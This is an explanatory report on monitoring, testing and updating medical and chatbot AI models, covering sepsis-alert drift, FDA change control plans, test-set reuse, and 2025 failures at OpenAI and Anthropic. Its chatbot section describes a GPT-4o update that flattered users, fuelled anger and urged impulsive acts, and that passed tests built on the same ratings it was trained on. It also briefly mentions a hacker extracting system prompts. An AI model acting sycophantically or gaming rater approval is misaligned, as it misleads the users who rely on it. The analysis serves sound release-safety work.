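Checks on the input mix are fast because nobody has to establish who had sepsis. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert was 9% in the week of the first COVID-19 case, then 11%, 15% and 21% in the next three weeks. The limit in the table would have triggered at the end of the third week, at most about a week before Michigan acted. The nurses were almost as quick, so the hospital also needs an easy way for staff to report problems.

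**Calibration.** If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk develop sepsis. The second version's score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The hospital has to use its own records to work out how often sepsis follows each range of scores, and then watch for changes. The AUC can miss these changes. If sepsis became half as common, the model could rank patients as well as before while the share of alerts that are right fell by almost half.

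Tuttle and colleagues used one threshold for all patients. Overall, it caught 62% of sepsis cases and gave false alerts for 12% of patients without sepsis. But it caught only 35% of cases in patients under 34, and it gave false alerts for 32% of patients over 69 who didn't have sepsis.

If the model catches 60% of sepsis cases, the margin of error on that figure is about 10 percentage points with 100 cases and 5 with 400. If sepsis occurs in 3.3% of stays, it takes roughly 3,000 stays to collect 100 cases and 12,000 to collect 400. The three hospitals in the Tuttle study had 1,049 cases in eleven weeks, which is plenty for a quarterly check. Only 54 of those cases were in patients under 34, so collecting 100 cases in that group would take almost five months.

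A computer can label thousands of stays by applying a definition such as Sepsis-3 to the records, but clinicians need to check a sample. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 random records. Even if all 35 labels were right, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%, by the rule of three. If the records came from all visits, probably only one or two involved sepsis. A better check would cover perhaps 100 stays labelled as sepsis and 100 in which staff treated an infection but the computer found no sepsis. Two clinicians would judge each stay independently, as for any expert-labelled test set.

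**Stopping use.** The limit depends on how many false alerts the hospital will accept for each right one. If that number is $w$, the alarm is worth having only while the share of alerts that are right is above

$$\frac{1}{1+w}$$

A hospital that accepts ten false alerts for each correct one needs at least 9% of alerts to be correct. In the Boston area, the second version of the model meets this minimum if the hospital counts stays (14.5% correct) but not if it counts hourly predictions (4%), so the hospital should count alerts as staff receive them. If reviewers check 200 alerts and find 10 correct, the rate is 5%, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. This is clearly below the minimum, so the hospital should pause the alarm.

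Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 60% of alerts should be correct. This much stricter limit would rule out the model, because Dutta and colleagues found that at most 50% of the second version's alerts were correct at any threshold.

Finlayson and colleagues list events that should prompt a review, including a more sensitive laboratory test, an update to the record software that redefines an input, and a merger that brings in rural patients. A hospital also needs another way to screen for sepsis while the alarm is off. The four health systems that tested the second version could not run both versions silently because their staff depended on the alerts.

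### When staff act on the alerts

Once staff respond to a model, the outcomes in the records no longer show what would have happened without it. This can distort the labels in two directions.

Suppose the model raises alerts for 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis if there were no alert. Staff give antibiotics early, and eight of the 20 recover before their organs begin to fail. Those eight never meet the definition of sepsis, so their alerts count as false, and the model appears to be right for 12 patients instead of 20. Retraining the model on these records would make it rate patients like those eight as low risk.

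The definition of sepsis causes the opposite error. Sepsis-3 requires signs of organ failure plus a suspected infection, and the records show a suspected infection when staff order a culture and give antibiotics. Suppose ten of the other 80 patients have kidney failure from a cause other than sepsis. If the alert prompts staff to order cultures and give antibiotics as a precaution, all ten count as sepsis cases. With both errors, the model appears to be right for 22 patients, which is close to the true 20 even though 18 of the 100 labels are wrong.

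Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated their accuracy figures in the second way. They point out that sepsis was as common after the new version arrived as before, and that each site had only replaced one alert with another. This is somewhat reassuring, but as the example shows, errors in opposite directions can leave the total number of cases almost unchanged.

Silent running before launch avoids the problem, which makes those first results especially valuable. After launch, clinicians can review records without seeing the score and judge whether each patient had an infection, not counting an antibiotic order as proof. That corrects the second error but not the first, because nobody can tell from a record whether a patient who recovered would otherwise have got worse. To measure that, a hospital could introduce the alerts in a few wards at a time, in random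 order, and compare wards with and without them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that TRIPOD+AI, the current reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require developers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect its later performance.

### How many hospitals test their models

A survey brief from ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024. Of these, 82% had evaluated accuracy for at least some models, including 71% that had done so for all or most. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had evaluated accuracy. After launch, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some models, and 58% had done so for all or most. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of those invited replied.

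An earlier study led by Paige Nong gave lower figures. It found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The surveys don't show how good the tests were. Healthcare Innovation covered a survey of 25 health-system executives in which 92% of organisations evaluated outside AI tools before use, but their methods ranged from formal test cases to small pilots.

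Hospitals with more money and expertise are more likely to test their models, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. Small hospitals also have fewer patients to test them on. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had a combined 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital would need almost a year to collect 100 cases, so it would have to pool its results with those of similar hospitals to check its alarm every three months.

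## Medical devices in the United States: updating a model under an approved plan

When a medical model's performance declines, the obvious remedy is to retrain it on newer data, but in the United States this can require permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA authorises devices by three main routes. 510(k) clearance requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices.

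Once a device is authorised, the company must generally make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining often counts as such a change because it can alter every output. A company that retrained every three months might need four submissions a year, which is a strong reason not to retrain. Companies generally keep the model locked after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for managing changes to medical AI.

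A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review future changes together with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts and the same kinds of example in the version reissued in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from its authorised plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction.

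### The three parts of a plan

The plan's **description of modifications** lists the changes the company intends to make. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the company can test, such as retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from more makes of scanner, or improving results for patients who were rare in the original data. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. The company also states how often it will update the device, whether people or software will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same update. Separate versions for different hospitals could help with the kind of variation between hospitals that affected Epic's sepsis model, but the company would then have many versions to test.

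In the modification protocol, the company sets out how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release the update for each change. A table links each change to its methods. The evaluation has to cover the whole device, including performance that the change was not meant to affect. This is close to Adelard's advice to revalidate completely after any change, except that the company agrees on the tests with the regulator years before it may need them.

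In the impact assessment, the company compares the modified device with the original for each change and weighs the benefits and risks. It then considers all the changes together. For example, making an alarm more sensitive and letting it accept a noisier sensor could each be acceptable alone but together produce too many false alarms.

### Versions, labels and failed updates

The FDA's section on version control mostly covers the plan rather than the model. Each plan has a title and version number, which the FDA quotes in its letter of authorisation. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission. If the company later applies for a change outside the plan, it summarises the updates it has already made, so that the FDA knows what the device now does. The FDA does not review those updates again.

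The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Comparing it only with the previous version would let small losses add up. Suppose an update may lower accuracy by at most three points, and four updates in a row each lower it by two. Each update passes when compared with the version before it, but the fourth leaves the device eight points less accurate than the one the FDA authorised.

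The label should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. After an update, the company adds what changed, how well the device now performs and what data it used. It should leave out planned changes it has not yet made, because a doctor might rely on a feature that isn't there. The FDA also asks whether users can read the new label before they install an update, and whether they can decline it.

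If an update does not meet its acceptance criteria, the company should record the failure and not release it. It may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test computer. This exception is reasonable but easy to abuse, since a company with a failed update has an incentive to look for such a cause. The guidance has less detail on updates that pass and then cause problems in use. One question in an appendix is whether the company will have criteria or a plan for going back to an earlier version. The company can do this only if it has kept an exact record of that version.

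### An alarm update from plan to release

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is software for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without losing much sensitivity.

The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so the figures here are invented. The original device catches 90% of episodes. The plan requires a statistically significant drop in false alarms and sets a non-inferiority margin of three points for sensitivity. This means that the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity must lie above −3 points. An update under this plan could go as follows:

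1. The company collects new recordings from the kinds of patient and hospital named in the plan, and sets some patients aside for testing.
2. It retrains the model on the other patients.
3. It runs the original, latest and retrained versions on the test patients, who had 1,000 unstable episodes. False alarms fall by a quarter. The retrained version catches 89.5% of episodes, and the interval for the change runs from −2 to +1 points, so it passes.
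4. It installs the new version on a real monitor and checks that the alarm still sounds.
5. It updates the label, informs the hospitals, files the test results and releases the version.

With only 200 episodes, the same half-point loss would have an interval from about −3.9 to +2.9, and the update would fail. A company that wants a narrow margin therefore has to collect enough cases.

The FDA also describes a change to this device that falls outside the plan. After retraining, the company notices that the model can predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The false alarm rate and sensitivity are as good as before, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the company needs a new submission. This also makes sense for patients, because a nurse who acts on a prediction may treat someone who would have been fine, while the original alarm sends her to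 a patient who is already unstable.

### Test data and the right answers

The FDA wants test data to be independent of the training and tuning data, and generally to come from different hospitals. The company also has to explain how it will keep its developers from accessing the test data and prevent anyone from secretly adding or deleting cases. In practice, the company would split the data by patient and log everyone who opens the test set.

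The FDA calls the method that produces the reference labels the "reference standard". If clinicians assign the labels, the company states how many there are, what qualifications they have, what information they see and how they settle disagreements. It should also consider whether the clinicians and the model tend to make the same mistakes, which would inflate the model's score.

An update can fall outside the plan if the reference standard changes, even when the plan lists the update itself. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. The choice of standard can affect measured accuracy. For Epic's second model, measured accuracy depended noticeably on the definition of sepsis.

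The company has to set its acceptance criteria in advance for a similar reason. SMIRK passed its test for repeated misses only because the test used a looser limit than the written requirement. An update with that result would have failed under an authorised plan.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose a company runs an old and a new version on the same 1,000 cases, with these results:

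| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 875 | 25 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%. The 935 cases on which both versions were right or both were wrong don't help to decide which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 65. If the versions were equally good, each of these cases would be like a coin toss, and about half would go each way. With $b$ errors fixed and $c$ new errors, the test statistic is

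$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-25)^2}{40+25} \approx 3.5$$

The usual threshold is 3.84, so the improvement is not quite statistically significant. The p-value is about 0.06, so two equally good versions would differ at least this much about 6% of the time. The 95% margin of error on the 1.5-point gain is about 1.6 points. If the company had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 cases, the margin would have been about 2.5 points.

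The interval for the change in accuracy runs from −0.1 to +3.1 points, so the update fails if the plan requires a significant improvement but passes if the plan only requires accuracy to fall by no more than three points.

Either way, the new version misclassifies 25 patients whom the old one got right. McNemar's test treats all errors as equal, but a missed cancer is usually much worse than a false alarm. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have cancer, and they account for only 4 of the 40 fixes but 14 of the 25 new errors. The new version then detects ten fewer of the 100 cancers, even though its overall accuracy is higher. The company should therefore measure performance separately for patients with and without cancer, and a clinician should look at all 25 new errors for a pattern, such as one type of scanner. The FDA also asks whether the company will rerun earlier patients' data on the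 new version, and whether it will tell those patients about differences that matter for their care.

Fibresolve is a real device updated under such a plan. It analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if any of these is missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, a study that involved the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

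| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The versions disagreed on ten patients. The totals imply that version 2 corrected eight errors and made two new ones, which gives a p-value of about 0.11 by an exact form of McNemar's test. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00, but their test compares how often the versions called patients positive, not how often they were correct. It correctly finds no difference, because both versions called exactly 63 patients positive.

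The plan allowed sensitivity to fall by up to ten points, and version 2 passed easily, with an interval from −1.2 to +9.1 points. But that margin is very loose for a device that finds 41% of cases. If the results had been reversed, with version 2 finding three fewer patients instead of three more, the interval would have run from about −9.1 to +1.2, and the update would still have passed.

### Wearing out a test set

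Fibresolve's 300 patients were the same ones the company had used to validate version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge this and say that none of them were in the training data. Reusing the patients makes the comparison more precise and saves the cost of a new clinical study. However, a test set becomes less trustworthy each time a company uses it to make a decision, even if the model never trains on it.

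One reason a model can do worse on new patients than in testing is that the team chose it for its high test score. Suppose a team tests 20 candidate models on the same 1,000 cases, and each is really right 90% of the time. Their scores will vary around 90% by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8% on average. The team releases that model and reports 91.8%, but it will be right 90% of the time on new patients. Real candidates share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

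The developers also learn from the test results. If the model failed on patients with pacemakers, they will probably collect more scans from such patients. This improves the model, but it improves the test score more, because the developers have fixed only the weaknesses that this test set happens to reveal.

The FDA deals with this in a single question, which asks what the company will do to stop its developers from learning too much about a test set that it uses repeatedly. A plan could answer with several measures:

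- The team chooses between candidates on the tuning data and tests only the final one.
- Someone outside the team holds the test set, records every run and reports only whether the model passed. The developers then can't study individual errors, so a clinician outside the team has to review them.
- The plan limits the number of tests and makes each one stricter. If the company expects five tests, a significance level of 1% for each keeps the overall chance of a false pass below about 5%.
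- The company uses a rotating test set and checks that any gain also appears on the newest cases.

The last measure requires the most resources because every new case needs a reference label. For Fibresolve, each label required a discussion among specialists and, for 95% of patients, a surgical tissue sample.

### How many devices have plans

Few companies use these plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

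Other counts are hard to reconcile with the figure of 43. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025, which already brings the total to 50. Inconsistent public records may explain part of the difference, because the FDA's database and the device's own summary did not match for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans.

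Few companies use the plans, and Dabek and colleagues concluded that the barriers remain unidentified. They found that both experienced and inexperienced manufacturers had obtained plans. Some companies may not need one. According to the professional society RAPS, an FDA official told a 2025 conference that companies still propose plans for changes that don't require a new submission.

The published descriptions vary in completeness. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment, and found all four for 72% of the plans. The radiology review scored public documents against eight points from the FDA's guidance and found an average score of five. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or how much drift would lead the company to retrain. The full plans may contain these details, since the FDA lets companies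 withhold trade secrets from the public, but a hospital deciding whether to accept automatic updates cannot tell from the summaries whether they do.

### Evidence and monitoring after sale

Critics say that the FDA requires too little evidence for the original authorisation, which also weakens any plan that holds later versions to the same standard. Of the AI devices cleared by December 2025, 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 devices, 60 of which had recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before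 sale could have caught some of the faults.

The industry association AdvaMed replies that the FDA already assesses each algorithm rigorously, including the quality of its data and its performance in the intended patients. AdvaMed's *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025) points out that, after sale, AI devices must follow the same rules on quality systems and reporting of harm as other devices. These rules work best for sudden, visible failures. If a model goes from missing 10% of tumours to missing 14%, this may never be reported, because no single miss looks unusual. *AEGIS* also criticises the rules because gradual decline is not a reportable event.

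Monitoring every device closely would be wasteful. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, proposes focusing monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and notes that the FDA can already order companies to collect data on some devices after sale. Targeted monitoring seems better than relying on reports of harm, but someone still has to work out which devices are unpredictable, and a model can become unpredictable when it is used on different patients.

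The FDA addressed monitoring in a separate draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device, published in January 2025. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the draft covers risk assessment, data management, validation and plans for detecting drift after sale. The agency's priorities for fiscal year 2026, set out in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, include the final version on the B-list and guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general on the A-list.

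### Generative AI

A change control plan relies on a test set that represents the device's use. Such a test set is much harder to build for a device that accepts any question and writes its own answer. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In August 2026, the FDA asked for advice in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and changes no rules. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

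In its discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA accepts that testing a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs may be impractical because the range is so large, as RAPS reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency is considering assessing these devices more as doctors are assessed, which Digital Health Insights describes as a possible mix of exams, supervised trials, regular reassessment and a defined scope of practice. Scrutiny would depend on how strongly the device directs or takes an action and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026).

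The comparison with doctors has limits. An examiner can assume that a student who can handle a hard case can also handle easy ones, but a language model may pass a hard exam and still fail at something simple. Supervised trials and reassessment would therefore probably have to provide more of the evidence than they do for doctors.

Many of these devices would also depend on a general-purpose model from another company. The FDA is considering letting the model's developer file technical information directly with the agency. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device company would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

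## Two chatbot failures of 2025: what tests and version records missed

A company that builds a product on another firm's model depends on that firm to notice when the model gets worse. In 2025, two of the largest providers were slow to notice. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began to withdraw it four days later. That summer, Anthropic's Claude models gave some customers degraded answers for more than a month. Both companies then published detailed accounts. OpenAI had changed the model's weights, and none of its release tests measured flattery. Anthropic's faults were outside the weights, so a version record that covered only the weights would not have revealed them.

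### How a flattering update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a chatbot. Engineers first train the model on examples of good answers. The model then writes answers to many prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

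This behaviour is usually called sycophancy. Besides praising users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to roll out the update |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
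| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version back, and paid users are still waiting, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported |

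(A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.)

The update had passed several checks before launch. OpenAI tested it with questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with sensitive topics such as suicide. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI also had tests for some kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

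No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules prohibited it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the same criticism to Fortune (2025). Traceability from hazard to test is supposed to expose this kind of gap, where a written requirement has no test linked to it.

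Experienced staff had also talked with the model at length, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and launched the update because users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poor evidence on this question because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please raters will do well on a test that measures how pleased they are.

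OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was expert opinion. Volunteers would try some updates early. OpenAI also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not done so in April because it expected the change to be subtle.

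### Three faults outside Claude's weights

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. Customers can reach it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

The routing fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long texts, of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who reached a wrong server would probably reach it again with the next message.

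A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even if a constant 0.8% of messages were misrouted, each independently of the others, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The corruption fault put stray characters into answers. A model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token, then picking one at random, with likely tokens picked more often. On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty setting on its servers with Google chips. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and a user who asked for code might find an obvious syntax error.

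The sampling fault could make the most likely token disappear, and it took a long chain of events to produce:

1. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers. The compiler, which translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chip, converted some of them to 32-bit numbers for speed.
2. Different parts of the calculation could then disagree about which token was the most likely, and that token was sometimes lost. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.
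3. In August 2025, engineers fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug. It affected a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results.

The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. Switching debugging tools on or off could also make it appear or disappear. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

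| Fault | Models affected | Began | Share of requests | Fixed or undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 0.8%, with a peak of 16% | Fix released on 4 September, in place on Anthropic's service and Vertex AI by 16 September |
| Corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Not published | 2 September |
| Sampling | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | Not published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

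### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. By then three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms, so some users had serious problems while others had none.

Anthropic's tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, for example by correcting its own code, and partly because the tests were noisy. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks and the model normally solves 90% of them. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of those fail, the score drops by 0.7 percentage points, which is less than the 1.9-point margin of error. A test run during the worst hour could have shown a much larger drop, but only if its requests took the same route as customers'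 requests instead of going to a correctly configured server.

Privacy rules slowed the work further. To protect customers, Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. As a result, engineers could not see many of the answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

Anthropic also announced success too early. On 9 September, Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted a notice in which the company said it had resolved two problems. Three days later, Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. Engineers could not reproduce the sampling fault on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there too as a precaution. That seems right, since restoring a version known to work takes little effort and can be done before anyone understands the fault.

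### Identifying weights and data exactly

A content hash identifies a model much better than a name does. "GPT-4o" referred to one set of weights on 23 April 2025 and another on 26 April. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. If a single bit of the file changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

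A large model is stored in many files, so a team hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and hashes the manifest to give the whole model one identifier. Converting the weights for another chip or to a lower precision changes the hash, so the converted copy needs its own entry, with a link to the original.

Datasets need the same treatment. A dataset snapshot is a frozen copy with a manifest that lists every example, its label and its hash. Snapshots can share one stored copy of each unchanged example, which saves a lot of space. If the team later deletes a person's data at their request, the old snapshot is no longer complete, and the team should note this in the manifest.

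Lineage connects these snapshots to the models. For every training run, the team records the starting weights, data snapshots, code, settings, reward signals and the hash of the resulting weights. It also records where generated data came from. An engineer can then trace a bad answer to its possible causes, or find every model that used a bad data set.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows why the forward direction matters. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often. The company later found that users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all answers, but those answers contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". By these figures, the word appeared about 78 times as often per answer with the Nerdy personality as without it. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had been giving higher scores to metaphors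 about creatures.

The goblins also spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI says that training carried the habit over, and that reusing the model's own answers as training data could reinforce it. GPT-5.5 had already begun training when the company found the cause, and its training data contained many mentions of goblins. Engineers could find these by searching for the word, but sycophancy has no telltale word, so a team would need lineage records to find all the data that a faulty reward had shaped.

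A team cannot recreate lost weights exactly from their lineage. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training spreads an enormous number of additions over many chips, and their order can vary from run to run. A team that wants to restore a model therefore has to keep the weights themselves.

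### Signed models

A hash reveals a changed file only if the person checking it has the right hash. An attacker who can replace the weights on a download site can probably replace the published hash too. A digital signature prevents this:

1. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key that it keeps secret.
2. The user's software checks the signature with the publisher's public key, which it obtained separately.
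3. The software hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. It loads the model only if everything matches.

A valid signature proves who published the files and that nobody has altered them since, but it is not evidence of the model's quality. OpenAI could have signed the sycophantic update like any other. An old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the software also needs a current list of approved releases. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so they cannot check a signature and have to trust the provider.

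### A release record and how to use it

Anthropic's faults show that a release record has to contain more than weights. The sampling fault depended on numerical precision, the compiler and the type of chip, and the routing fault depended on how servers were configured. The system prompt also belongs in the record. Fortune reported that after the GPT-4o rollback, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the prompts from before and after it, and he pointed to differences that might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, so without a dated record, an outsider can't easily tell whether a difference caused the problem or was an attempt to fix it.

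The record should also identify the test set and the grader (the people, program or model that scores the answers). In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different reports, because its policies, graders and data sets change over time.

In an invented example, a water company runs a model on its own servers to answer questions about bills. These are its records for two releases, with the hashes shortened:

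| Item | Release 13 | Release 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 March | 7 April |
| Weights | 9f2c…e41a | 9f2c…e41a |
| Training data | 47d0…b9c3 | 47d0…b9c3 |
| Training code | 8be1…02f7 | 8be1…02f7 |
| System prompt | Version 21 | Version 22 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.3, top-p 0.99 | Temperature 0.3, top-p 0.99 |
| Precision when picking tokens | 32-bit | 16-bit |
| Compiler and serving software | Build 5.2 | Build 5.3 |
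| Hardware | Four type A chips | Four type A chips |
| Longest text allowed | 32,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Test set and grader | Questions 6, grader 3 | Questions 6, grader 3 |
| Result | 368 of 400 correct | 371 of 400 correct |
| Approved by | Safety lead | Safety lead |
| Version to restore if it fails | Release 12 | Release 13 |

(Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. A top-p of 0.99 limits the choice to the most likely tokens, which together have a probability of 99%.)

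In late April, customers complain that the assistant sometimes gets a digit wrong when it repeats an account number. The weights have the same hash in releases 13 and 14, so new training cannot be the cause. The company first moves all customers back to release 13. An engineer then rebuilds release 14 on a spare server from the record and asks it one of the failed questions 200 times, because the model picks tokens randomly and a single attempt proves little. Release 14 gets 12 answers wrong, while release 13 gets none wrong.

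Only three items differ between the releases, so the engineer restores the old version of each, one at a time. The errors continue with the old prompt and the old software build, but stop with the old 32-bit precision. The 400 test questions had not revealed the fault because none contained an account number. The team adds questions that do and prepares release 15.

The company was right to restore all of release 13 rather than just its precision setting. Nobody had tested the new prompt and new software together with the old precision, and an untested combination can have new faults, as Anthropic found when it removed its workaround. A rebuilt release may not reproduce a fault that appears only when a server is busy, so the record ideally includes how many requests the server was handling at once.

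Keeping old releases also helps a team rule out possible causes of a problem. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and Codex Team, 2025) describes a week-long investigation in which engineers tested every version of the command-line tool from 0.40 onwards and two months of prompt changes. They also compared the exact tokens that several months of software versions had sent to the model, and found two extra line breaks, which were harmless. The investigation found no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and the team removed it. A bug also made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

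### Staged rollout and tests on live systems

In a staged rollout, a provider gives a new release to perhaps 1% of users, compares them with everyone else, and then expands to 10%, 50% and 100% if nothing looks wrong. It keeps the old release running so it can switch back quickly. The wait at each stage, sometimes called a soak period, allows time for slower problems to appear.

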